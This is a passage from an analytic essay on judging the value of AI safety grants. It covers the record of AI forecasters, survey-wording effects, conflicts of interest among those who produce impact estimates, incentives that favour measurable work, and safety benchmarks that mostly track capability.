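Forecasters also underestimated AI progress before the tournament. In 2021, they predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this a dramatic underestimate and adds that forecasters' predictions were too low again in a follow-up contest for 2023. AI experts did worse than the forecasters in that contest, but better than them in the tournament.

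In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of experts and superforecasters how the best AI system would score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% before the institute published the forecasts. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

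A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 solved five of only 15 problems on the test. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time. The chance that at least one model does so by luck is higher when many take the test, so the top score is likely to be partly luck, as is the estimate for the best-looking of many grants. The forecast was probably too low, but the result may exaggerate the error.

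METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the panel's April 2026 survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, about 18 minutes short of the median forecast with over seven months of the year left.

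Forecasts have also moved later. Grace and colleagues repeated 18 questions from a 2016 survey about when AI would manage particular tasks, and researchers in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for 15 of them. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic of the AI Futures Project all moved their expected dates for AGI later during 2025. In 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again.

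Moving an AGI forecast to a later date doesn't prove the earlier date was wrong, because AGI has no agreed arrival date to check against. Careful forecasters should also revise in both directions, since anyone who can predict their next revision should make it now. Repeated underestimates of AI test scores look more like a bias that forecasters could correct in advance. But they can't assume the same correction applies equally to the arrival of AGI, let alone to the risk of extinction.

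### Answers that depend on the question

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They worded some questions differently for different respondents, so the answers show how much the wording mattered.

Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so it is hard to see how both dates could be right. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. One possible cause is that the people asked about occupations had first considered specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Another is that only the task question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption.

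The answer format also affected the forecasts. Some people named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the probability for fixed years, and their answers implied that this point was 34 years away.

Wording had less effect on estimates of extinction. Three versions of the question produced medians of 5% or 10%, though that difference would still double a donor's estimate of a grant's value. Between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. The share was 51% when the question was about people losing control of AI and 47% when it was about AI advances of any kind. Losing control is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be the more likely outcome, but a four-point difference between separate groups could be chance. All three questions counted permanent disempowerment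 as well as extinction, so the medians aren't directly comparable with the tournament's 0.38% and 3%.

Organisers can also misreport people's answers. The expert panel's first report gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP* objected that the panel had judged which of the three scenarios would fit best, not whether any of them would come true, and the institute agreed to correct this. The reader also suspected that the answers weren't probabilities, because the question asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030. Someone who sees a 70% chance that progress will be slow and that all panellists will then choose the slow scenario might answer 100%, because that is the most likely share.

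Asking the same people the same question repeatedly keeps the wording constant, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests may help separate real changes of mind from noise. The institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate AI's likely importance in 2040 twice, nine months apart. Average ratings rose in both groups, and more among superforecasters, but individual ratings moved in both directions. About 15% of participants raised their rating by more than one point on the scale, and 11% lowered it by more than one. However, repeating a question can't show which wording was right.

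### How fine a probability can be

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested whether it is useful to distinguish a 60% chance from a 70% one despite the noise in forecasts. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people, who had answered 380 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into equal bins, rounded each forecast to the middle of its bin and measured how much accuracy fell.

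Their main measure was the *Brier score*, the average squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The table shows how much rounding raised the score on average.

| Number of bins | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three | 12% | 236% |
| Two | 31% | 562% |

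A few questions inflate the averages for superforecasters, but their median losses were still 10%, 55% and 142%. Forecasters who had an hour of training in probability, or who worked in teams, could make finer distinctions, while numeracy and education made little difference. An AI safety funder who thinks a group has a 35% chance of publishing by June should therefore write down "35%" rather than "unlikely".

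This result doesn't carry over to forecasts of extinction. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say their data can't describe forecasts over several years. Their evidence is also weakest for small probabilities. When they split the probability scale into seven bins and rounded forecasts in the lowest bin (below about 14%) to its midpoint, the median score for forecasters as a whole improved slightly, and only the superforecasters clearly lost accuracy.

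Another problem is that these forecasts can't be checked against enough outcomes. To tell a 3% risk from a 0.38% risk, researchers would need to follow about a hundred independent risks of the same kind, each for its full period. If none of them happened, 3% would start to look too high, because there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no events if each risk were really 3%. Forecasters of world politics can get a hundred outcomes in a few years, but a forecast about the whole 21st century gets only one.

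Rounding the extinction estimates wouldn't help a donor, who needs to distinguish between small probabilities more finely than anyone has shown they can. With seven bins, the estimates of 0.38%, 3% and 10% would all fall in the lowest and become about 7%. The hypothetical grant would then cost about $350 per expected life saved, whichever group the donor trusted.

### Forecasting what a donation would achieve

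A funder can avoid some of these problems by forecasting a nearer outcome, as FutureSearch did when it used its AI system to assess 18 funding proposals. A project counted as a success only if, by the end of 2028, a named outside actor took a publicly documented action that was based on the project's new work and required significant resources. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, success meant that two leading AI companies or government safety institutes documented using its tools in official evaluations. The system estimated a 21% chance of success with no donation and a 31% chance with a donation of nearly $2 million.

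*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that AI forecasters trailed professional human forecasters in four quarterly comparisons on the forecasting site Metaculus from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though one of the gaps could have been due to chance. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that by May 2026, AI systems were approaching the accuracy of Metaculus users' combined forecast but remained far behind the professionals. These comparisons don't show how well any AI system forecasts the effect of a donation.

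In 2029, anyone will be able to count how many of the 18 outcomes occurred. The forecasts add up to about 5.9 successes if the donor gives nothing and about 8.5 if the donor meets every request. If the outcomes are independent, the actual count could easily differ from either total by two through chance, so it will be a poor test of whether donations make the predicted difference.

A funder could test that by choosing at random which proposals to support. If the average gain were 14 percentage points, as in these forecasts, the usual 80% chance of detecting it would require about 180 funded proposals and 180 unfunded ones. Most funders couldn't manage that many alone, but several could together over a few years.

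The forecasts are little help in deciding which proposal deserves the money. ControlAI's predicted gain of 31 points would cost $1 million, while a gain of 10 points for AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, would cost only $50,000. The camp therefore gains over six times as many points per dollar, but its target is for established safety organisations to adopt two pieces of research, while ControlAI's is to get politicians' signatures. The gains also depend on how difficult a target FutureSearch set. The Tarbell Center gained only three points partly because its target was already 78% likely, and a target of ten official citations might have left more room for a donation to make a difference.

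FutureSearch left out projects that didn't fit the question, such as shared workspaces and efforts to raise public awareness. It also warned that its system gives less weight to a project's warning signs if they barely affect the chance of the chosen outcome. A project can do harm and still count as a success by this measure, for example if an AI company adopts a safety tool because it makes a dangerous product easier to sell.

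## Who produces the estimates and what they stand to gain

Most producers of impact estimates for AI safety work have some stake in the results, though it isn't always financial. FutureSearch has a financial stake because it sells AI forecasting, and forecasts that donors find useful also advertise its product.

### Producers and their interests

Training programmes often assess themselves. ARENA, which teaches machine-learning skills for AI safety work, called its fifth round highly successful by four criteria of its own, such as recruiting strong participants and speeding up their move into the field. ARENA reported that during its seventh round, participants' average confidence that technical AI safety was the right career for them rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10. Participants who were already this confident at the start might well have entered the field anyway, and the ratings don't measure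 how many would have.

AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into research teams for a few weeks, paid an outside firm, Arb Research, to assess it. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) estimated that the camp spends about $12,000 to $30,000 per new safety researcher it produces. AI Safety Camp quoted a preliminary version of this estimate when it appealed for money to avoid closing. The full range was $6,000 to $60,000. Holton and Yagudin assumed that the camp did no harm and left out the quality of the research. Arb disclosed that both its directors had attended the camp. One of them, Gavin Leech, also appears in the results as a typical example of a researcher the camp produced. The lead evaluator, Sam Holton, worked independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment before publication. The Center for AI Safety had likewise commissioned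 its 2023 models of conference events and student programmes.

Funders assess work they have paid for. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Austin, 2025) ranked channels by the viewing time they produce per dollar. Austin Chen, who signed with his first name, founded Manifund, a platform where donors fund charitable projects. Marcus Abramovitch distributes grants through it. In Manifund's edition of the article, Chen wrote that AI safety videos were among the site's most popular projects, that Manifund might support more of them, and that he wanted better estimates of the work it funds. A funder in this position gains from learning which grants work, but a bad result reflects badly on its past choices. Founders Pledge was in the same position when it described the value of its five AI grants from the first half of 2026.

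Careers organisations have reason to want the careers they recommend to look valuable. 80,000 Hours spent about $126,000 on one of the videos in Manifund's ranking, and supplied the costs and viewing data itself.

Independent writers may have a personal decision at stake, such as Hazem's choice of career. Dickens, replying to Trazzi, offered to produce cost-effectiveness estimates on commission.

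Critics tend to explain estimates by the motives of the people who make them. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, attributes bold claims about AI partly to the worldviews of people with a stake in it and partly to the temptation to profit from the economic and political turmoil around it. Knowing why people make a claim doesn't settle whether it is true.

### A funder's ranking and a creator's reply

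Manifund's ranking shows how people with a stake in an estimate can affect it without inventing data. The score multiplied viewing time per dollar by ratings for the audience's importance, how well the message came across, and how closely it matched the evaluator's values. Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos and had a grant through Manifund, argued that his TikTok channel should have scored 389 instead of 18.

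The dispute was partly about facts. Trazzi said the viewing time figure was about ten times too low and the work had cost $8,000, not $24,000. Abramovitch welcomed data corrections but insisted on counting the weeks Trazzi had worked unpaid, which brought the cost to $26,000. With Trazzi's viewing time and Abramovitch's cost, the score would be about 120.

The quality ratings were harder to settle. Trazzi rated his TikTok clips at 1.0 and his YouTube channel at 2.7, while the evaluators rated them at 0.1 and 0.2. Another commenter, Neel Nanda, thought the evaluators' rating was unreasonably low for the YouTube channel but might be fair for TikTok.

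The choice of measure mattered too. When Dickens ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok account came first, with six times as many as the next channel. Abramovitch said that creators generally wanted a method that gave them better numbers, partly because of human nature and partly because they had made the videos with their own assumptions in mind.

### Who joins, what gets published and what stays private

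People who think AI is very dangerous are more likely to work on making it safe. Suppose half of the people who study the arguments put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the other half at 2%, for an average of 11%. If the worried half are nine times as likely to join the field, its members' average estimate will be about 18%. Surveying more members won't reveal the bias, because they all chose to join.

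The higher estimate might still be more accurate if the people who were more worried understood the arguments better. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had not chosen to work on AI, and their median estimate of extinction risk from AI was about an eighth of the AI experts'. Self-selection may explain part of that gap, but the experts also forecast AI progress more accurately.

Surveys add another source of bias, because people with strong views are more likely to answer. Holton and Yagudin surveyed AI Safety Camp's former participants and received 24 replies, from about a tenth of them. Four of the 24, or 16.7%, said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start safety research. Holton and Yagudin also traced the careers of 101 participants from three camps and found that eight, or 7.9%, had plausibly changed direction after attending. Response bias may not explain the difference,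 because if the true rate were 7.9%, 24 random replies would still include four or more such answers about one time in nine. But using the survey figure instead of the career figure would have halved the estimated cost per researcher.

Organisations also publish selectively, since one that gets a poor estimate of its own impact has little reason to post it. Suppose many programmes are equally good, the staff of each estimate its impact, and only the higher half of the estimates are published. The published figures will be too high by 0.8 standard deviations on average. With errors as large as those for the invented $1 million grant, that is typically a factor of three. This bias affects even a reader who picks a published estimate at random, whereas the optimizer's curse affects readers who pick the highest one.

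Funders seldom publish their reasons for rejecting a proposal. *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* describes donors who hesitate to support a project because the large funders might have rejected it. Open Philanthropy turned down the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group whose director claimed not to know what criteria Open Philanthropy used.

An unexplained rejection by a large funder can greatly lower the chance that a proposal is good. Suppose half of the proposals that look promising to an outsider are good, and the funder accepts 80% of the good ones and 20% of the poor ones. Only 20% of the proposals it rejects are good. If a group never applied, or was rejected for a reason unrelated to quality, the chance that its proposal is good remains 50%. Outside donors often can't tell which of these cases applies.

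Chen thinks donors lose little to this problem compared with what they could gain by helping the field grow. A commenter on Manifund's announcement of Manival, an AI tool for scoring proposals, thought the problem deserved more attention when the donation is large, the organisation has existed for a while or the project is risky.

### Industry sponsorship in health economics

Medicine has the best measurements of how interests affect estimates. *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis* (Xie and Zhou, 2022) examined 8,192 analyses published between 1976 and 2021. Drug, device and biotechnology companies fully or partly funded 2,437 of them. Each analysis gave the extra cost of a treatment per additional *quality-adjusted life year*, a year of life weighted by how healthy it is.

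In the industry-sponsored analyses, 78.1% of treatments saved money or cost less than $50,000 per year gained, compared with 65.4% in the others. After adjusting for disease and study design, Xie and Zhou found that the odds of a result below $50,000 were about twice as high with industry sponsorship. Among the 5,877 analyses in which the new treatment worked better but cost more, industry-sponsored estimates of the cost per year gained were 33% lower than the others (95% interval 26% to 40%).

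The gap appeared in analyses that used models, which combine inputs from many sources and project them far ahead, but it was not significant in analyses that used patient data from a single trial. Xie and Zhou suggest that industry-sponsored modellers tended to choose inputs that favoured the sponsor's product, while trial registration had made trials more transparent. AI safety estimates are much more like the model-based analyses than the trial-based ones.

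Trusting only the better-rated studies would not have avoided the gap. Industry-sponsored analyses were more likely to have a quality rating above 5 out of 7, and the gap was significant among analyses rated above 3.

Companies may also mainly sponsor analyses of their most promising products, which would produce some of the gap without bias. But the true bias could be larger than 33%, because companies can choose not to publish unfavourable results.

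A 33% reduction is small by the standards of AI safety estimates. Removing it from the invented grant would raise the cost from $250 to about $370 per expected life saved. But health modellers have to work with known prices and published trials, while nobody can check most inputs to an AI safety estimate. If a producer skewed each of the grant's four uncertain factors enough to lower the cost by 33%, the combined error would be about fivefold, and the correct cost would be about $1,240.

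No one could repeat the study for AI safety today. Health economists have thousands of estimates in one unit, a registry that records who paid, and many analyses without industry funding. AI safety has only a few public estimates, in different units such as basis points, research years and viewer-minutes, and hardly any come from people with no stake. The estimates also vary too much. If their standard deviation is two orders of magnitude, detecting a 33% difference would take about 2,100 estimates from interested producers and as many from disinterested ones.

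### Why so few outsiders evaluate

When Trazzi asked in September 2025 whether there was an equivalent of GiveWell for AI safety, Chen replied that there wasn't, partly because few people can do such analyses well, and they need a thick skin to criticise colleagues in a small field where opinions spread by word of mouth. Chen also said that large funders gain little from publishing their analyses, since they will have money either way and publication exposes them to criticism. A Longview staff member replied that Longview advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, but smaller donors can't rely on that service.

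Lydia Nottingham had tried to start filling the gap that May, in *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’*. She had about 20 hours to assess more than 50 organisations. She found some of them only because they were raising money on Manifund, where the only information for donors was often an organisation's own appeal. GiveWell, by comparison, opened more than 200 formal grant investigations in 2025 and spent tens of thousands of hours on research.

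The efforts since then have been small. Nottingham, Chen and a colleague built Manival in a couple of weeks. It searches the web, scores a proposal on criteria the user chooses, and combines the scores. A commenter who tested it found that it had marked a proposal down for lacking information about the team's background, although the proposal included plenty. The ranking of video channels followed in September 2025. Abramovitch and Chen's combined work on it amounted to about a quarter of one full-time job. As of April 2026, Manifund had no similar analyses planned.

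That month, *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced a public database of AI safety projects seeking money, with comments and endorsements from reviewers. An unnamed donor is paying for the platform and a first grant round of $1 million, and Chen is an adviser. By the end of July, FutureSearch was using the database as one of its sources of proposals to forecast. The database makes evaluation more open, but the people and money still come from within the field.

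### Does a stake make an estimate wrong?

Insiders often know facts that outsiders have to guess. Abramovitch assumed that viewers watched about half of each AI Species video, but the channel's creator told him that 30% to 35% was more realistic. Rational Animations, another channel, reported spending $4.4 million, about a quarter more than he had estimated. Both corrections made the channels look less cost-effective, even though they came from the people with the most to gain from a good score.

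Having an interest in a conclusion doesn't make the argument for it wrong. MIRI paid for Kaas's defence of charities that try to prevent extinction, but readers can check his reasoning about priors. Trazzi's *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025) proposes extra credit for original work, which would have counted against him because most of his recent posts were clips of other people's interviews. Funding matters more when readers have to take an input on trust, such as the share of risk that a research field can remove.

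Sceptics are a selected group too. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) classifies doubts about AI risk, looks for their root causes, and compares them with other kinds of scientific scepticism. He also proposes ways to make AI researchers less sceptical, so he isn't a neutral judge. He and Grba explain opposite beliefs by the circumstances of the people who hold them, and both could be partly right.

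AI companies have a motive to understate the danger, because a low estimate helps them avoid regulation and reassure customers. They can also gain from exaggerating how powerful their systems are, which may make the danger look greater. So a donor can't correct for everyone's motives by adjusting all estimates in the same direction.

### Practices that would help

Publishing the whole model lets outsiders find mistakes. Trazzi posted his corrections within a day after the ranking appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, and a reader caught the false forecast in Hazem's model. An editorial published alongside Xie and Zhou's study called for open-source models and more independent analyses, according to McMaster University's *Industry-funded studies more likely to find new treatments cost effective*. But even a completely open model can depend on guesses. *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness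 analysis* (2022), an opinion article, criticizes reporting standards in health economics for accepting lifetime simulations driven by assumptions.

Evaluators could also state their criteria before they see the results, which would stop them from choosing whichever measure looks best. Trial-based analyses show no significant sponsorship gap, which fits this idea, although trials differ from models in other ways. The criteria also need to be ones that a programme could fail. For instance, a programme that compares its participants with narrowly rejected applicants could name in advance the result that would count as failure.

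A reviewer who expects the estimate to be wrong has more reason to look for faults than a friendly colleague. In its critiques of GiveWell, the Happier Lives Institute identified specific assumptions and calculated how much each one mattered. Such reviews are better at finding errors than at producing agreement, as the tournament's four months of argument showed. The evaluated group should not pay the reviewer or decide whether the review is published. Several funders could share the cost, since a donor who hasn't yet chosen a grant has good reason to want an accurate answer.

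The evidence for publishing rejected grants is indirect and comes mainly from the nudge trials, where the complete record was much less favorable than the published one. Publishing rejections would also let researchers check whether those projects later succeeded with other funding. Brooks promised to publish every application, review and decision in the first grant round. He acknowledged that public criticism could harm applicants, and he hadn't decided how to handle negative comments. One option was to show them only to verified funders, which would protect applicants but keep the criticism from everyone else.

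## Whether reliance on numbers favours measurable work

Criteria fixed in advance are much easier to apply to a fellowship than to policy advice or conceptual research. A fellowship can set a target of 20 graduates publishing safety research within two years, and anyone can check whether it was met. An adviser who persuades an official to drop a clause from a bill may have to keep quiet about it, and a researcher who clarifies what it means for an AI system to have goals may wait a decade for others to use the idea.

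Funders who depend on quantitative estimates may overvalue work with countable outputs relative to work with diffuse, delayed or secret effects, and so choose measurable proposals over better ones. Grantees might also spend their time on whatever funders count.

### Paying for what can be counted

A standard economic model of how grantees would respond comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). Its main example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity and writing, which the tests didn't cover. One South Carolina teacher gave her geography students the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

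In the model, a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one the employer can't. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best reward per unit of measured effort is:

reward = B₁ − k × B₂

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task, and k is the unmeasured effort the worker drops for each unit of measured effort added. Suppose an hour of training, which is measured, is worth $100, an hour of policy advice, which is not, is worth $150, and each extra hour of training displaces half an hour of advice. The best reward for training is then $25 an hour, which is the $100 value of the training minus the $75 of lost advice. If training makes advice easier, perhaps because former students now work in government, k is negative and the best reward is above $100.

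Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that the best reward for the measured task is zero if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task and the worker can switch effort freely between the two. Their example is a builder who divides effort between finishing on time and taking care over the work. On a fixed fee, the builder willingly does a certain amount of work and divides it as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds any bonus for punctuality, the builder earns the most by neglecting care altogether.

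In an invented example, a group of 25 people runs a course and advises officials. Assigning n people to the course produces 3√n units of value, and assigning n people to advice produces 4√n. The group divides its staff to maximise the value its funder counts.

| Share of the advice's value that the funder counts | Staff on the course | Staff on advice | Value of the course | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
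| All | 9 | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| Half | 17.3 | 7.7 | 12.5 | 23.6 |
| A quarter | 22.5 | 2.5 | 14.2 | 20.6 |
| None | 25 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

A funder who stops counting advice sees the course's value rise by two-thirds, while the group's total value falls by 40%.

People who join a group because they care about AI risk probably respond less to such incentives than the model assumes. But a funder can produce the same result even if no group changes what it does, by renewing grants to groups that run courses and dropping groups that give advice.

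### What the funding data show

Public totals mostly break AI safety funding down by funder. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists about $570 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026, with some double counting, and doesn't break either total down by type of work. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) attributes about $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34 million to AI, but doesn't separate research from policy or training. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) combines technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in one figure, which rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025.

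Sorting Coefficient's published grants wouldn't fill the gap, because some of its largest grants are missing from the public database. According to Manifund, the database leaves out a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution. That grant equals two-thirds of the total that Coefficient's main AI fund lists for 2026 so far.

*A genealogy of AI safety* counts events in the field's history and finds that the share concerning foundations and strategy fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. This fits the worry that reliance on numbers favours measurable work, since experiments produce results sooner than philosophy does. But researchers in 2010 had no large language models to experiment on, so the shift could equally reflect better opportunities. Funding for AI governance also grew after the release of ChatGPT, although the effects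 of governance work are hard to count. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on governance invites work on policy, law, international coordination and strategic analysis.

Grantmakers rely more on intuition than on metrics, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, tended to spend around an hour on each grant, according to NunoSempere. The GTR AI Safety Fund, launched in September 2026, backs people rather than set projects. Intuition could still favour measurable work, because a reviewer with an hour will probably notice a list of papers before a private conversation with a minister. Pressure on reviewers' time is also growing, since *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* predicts that a new grantmaker at Coefficient will direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year.

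Some grantees seem to think that countable results persuade donors. In an appeal on Manifund that raised $135,000, Apart Research described itself as a proven pipeline that turns technical talent from more than 26 countries into published contributors. Lightcone runs a venue and websites for the field. Thomas Larsen, who gave it at least $10,000, thought it had been hugely impactful but couldn't get money from many of the usual sources. He disclosed a conflict of interest, and funders may have refused for reasons unrelated to measurement.

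None of this evidence separates the effect of measurability from the effect of merit. A better test would compare proposals that reviewers thought equally good. The first grantmaking.ai round funded 33 of 581 applications, and reviewers endorsed 91. Brooks promised to publish the applications and reviews, which would let a researcher check whether endorsed proposals with countable outputs won funding more often than other endorsed proposals. If the 91 included all 33 winners and half of the 91 had countable outputs, the test would probably detect a difference in funding rates only if it were nearly 30 percentage points or larger.

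### When a safety benchmark measures capability

Countable results can also mislead funders about measurable work. Technical researchers often report progress as a higher score on a *benchmark*, a standard test for AI models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether higher scores on safety benchmarks reflect anything beyond more capable models. It combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then measured how closely the ranking of up to 26 chat models on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability. The table gives some of the correlations, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

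| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around safeguards | −31% |
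| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability.

A benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still measure the right thing, since more capable models may really repeat fewer myths. But in that case models would probably have improved anyway as companies made them more capable, so a donor who credits the whole gain to a grant overstates its counterfactual impact. The donor can partly avoid this mistake by asking researchers to compare the same model with and without their method.

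Small choices of metric also matter. The Brier score, used earlier to grade forecasters, rewards both accuracy and *calibration*, which means, for example, being right about 70% of the time when claiming 70% confidence. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration alone. A funder who wants better-calibrated models but judges them by Brier score could end up paying for general accuracy. Ren and colleagues think some researchers present capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers, but they don't measure how often this happens.

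Later studies found similar problems. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with one another. In one question from a popular bias test, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on this test matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues caution that benchmarks for the same safety concept may disagree because the concept has several parts rather than because the tests are poor.

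A scoring rule can reward a system that makes no judgment. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited R-Judge, a test in which models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a system that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right about 53% of the time, which gives it a headline score of 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

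Most safety benchmarks also test models under conditions very different from those that worry funders. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed about 210 benchmarks and found that 68% rely on isolated, single-turn exchanges with a model. Only 38% explicitly base their definitions or proxies on an established framework, regulation or social standard.

### Two decision rules with opposite biases

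Whether numbers favour measurable work depends on how the funder uses them. In an invented example, a course and a policy adviser each ask for $1 million. The course's median estimate is 0.005 basis points of risk removed, with a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of three of that. The adviser's median is 0.002 basis points, with a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 100 of that. Both estimates follow lognormal distributions.

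| What the funder ranks | Course | Adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 0.0017 | 0.00002 |
| Median | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Mean, taken literally | 0.006 | 0.10 |
| Mean, corrected with a narrow prior | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Mean, corrected with a wide prior | 0.006 | 0.03 |

A funder who insists on strong evidence might use the low end of the range, and would rate the course about 80 times as highly as the adviser. A funder who ranks proposals by raw expected value would rate the adviser 16 times as highly as the course, because a wide range raises the mean. Ranking by raw expected value therefore favours the least measurable work, and the optimizer's curse makes this bias worse when there are many proposals.

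The last two rows both use a prior median of 0.001 basis points, and the prior's standard deviation determines which proposal ranks higher. With a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, the course scores twice as high as the adviser. With two orders of magnitude, the adviser scores about five times as high as the course.

AI safety funders are closer to the expected-value rule. Nobody has trial evidence that any project prevents an AI catastrophe, so a funder with GiveWell's standards of evidence would support almost none of this work. Coefficient's Project Tailwind offers $200,000 to $2 million to founders whose organisations barely exist yet. But few funders rank proposals by calculated expected value, and their scepticism about spectacular claims works like an informal prior. A strong bias towards measurable work therefore seems unlikely across the field. Such a bias is more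 plausible in decisions to renew grants, because by then a course has results to show and an adviser may not.

### Using proxies without trusting them too much

Some benchmarks have failed, which is a reason to test proxies, and a few have done well. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, models that refused harmful multi-step tasks in one benchmark also tended to resist a separate set of jailbreaks. The correlation was 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge, though with only 19 models it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.97. Desai and colleagues found that a benchmark for excessive refusal of harmless requests matched others of its kind better than capability tests. These results show that the benchmarks agree with other tests, which is weaker evidence than agreement with real-world harm.

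Funders could test their own proxies in the same way. A funder of training programmes could record each programme's graduates and papers now, then ask reviewers in five years which participants had produced work that others built on. If the number of papers didn't predict this, the funder could stop using it. NunoSempere recommends estimating intermediate outputs, such as papers and contacts with policymakers, adjusted for quality. He warns against adding up points on a checklist, because a project with twice the score isn't necessarily twice as valuable.

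Evaluators can give unmeasured work a wide range instead of a value of zero. In the example of the 25-person group, counting half the value of advice reduces the total by only 6%, while counting none reduces it by 40%. Evaluators still need a prior, or the wide range will make the advice look far too valuable.

Some remedies don't involve estimates. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and attaching stronger incentives to the first job. A funder could likewise set targets for a course and give advisers a fixed grant for several years. Funders could also award prizes for finished work. Between July and September 2026, the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction, paid $75,000 for existing work. Its judges could read the work before paying for it, although they still had to guess how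 much it would matter for future AI systems.

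## Explicit calculation against heuristic judgment

Funders who want to give credit for work they can't measure have to decide how much weight to give a rough calculation relative to their other reasons for or against a proposal. Three years after making his case for Bayesian priors, Holden Karnofsky described two ways of doing this in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In *sequence thinking*, a funder breaks a decision into a series of questions, makes a best guess on each and accepts whatever the guesses together imply. In *cluster thinking*, a funder considers the decision from several perspectives, notes which option each one favours, and weighs the perspectives against each other, limiting how much any uncertain one can count.

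The limit depends on what Karnofsky calls *robustness*, roughly the chance that a conclusion would stay the same given more information or a better model.

### A vaccination charity and a space charity

In Karnofsky's example, Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus, and Charity B does basic research to improve the odds that humanity eventually settles space. A donor who uses sequence thinking first estimates the lives each saves per dollar. The donor halves A's estimate because the costs may be understated and the evidence overstated, then halves it again because of doubts about the organisation. The donor cuts B's estimate by 95% because the calculation is speculative, then cuts what remains in turn by 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% because experts seem to prefer A, and 95% because charities like A have a better record. B still has the higher estimate, so the donor picks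 B.

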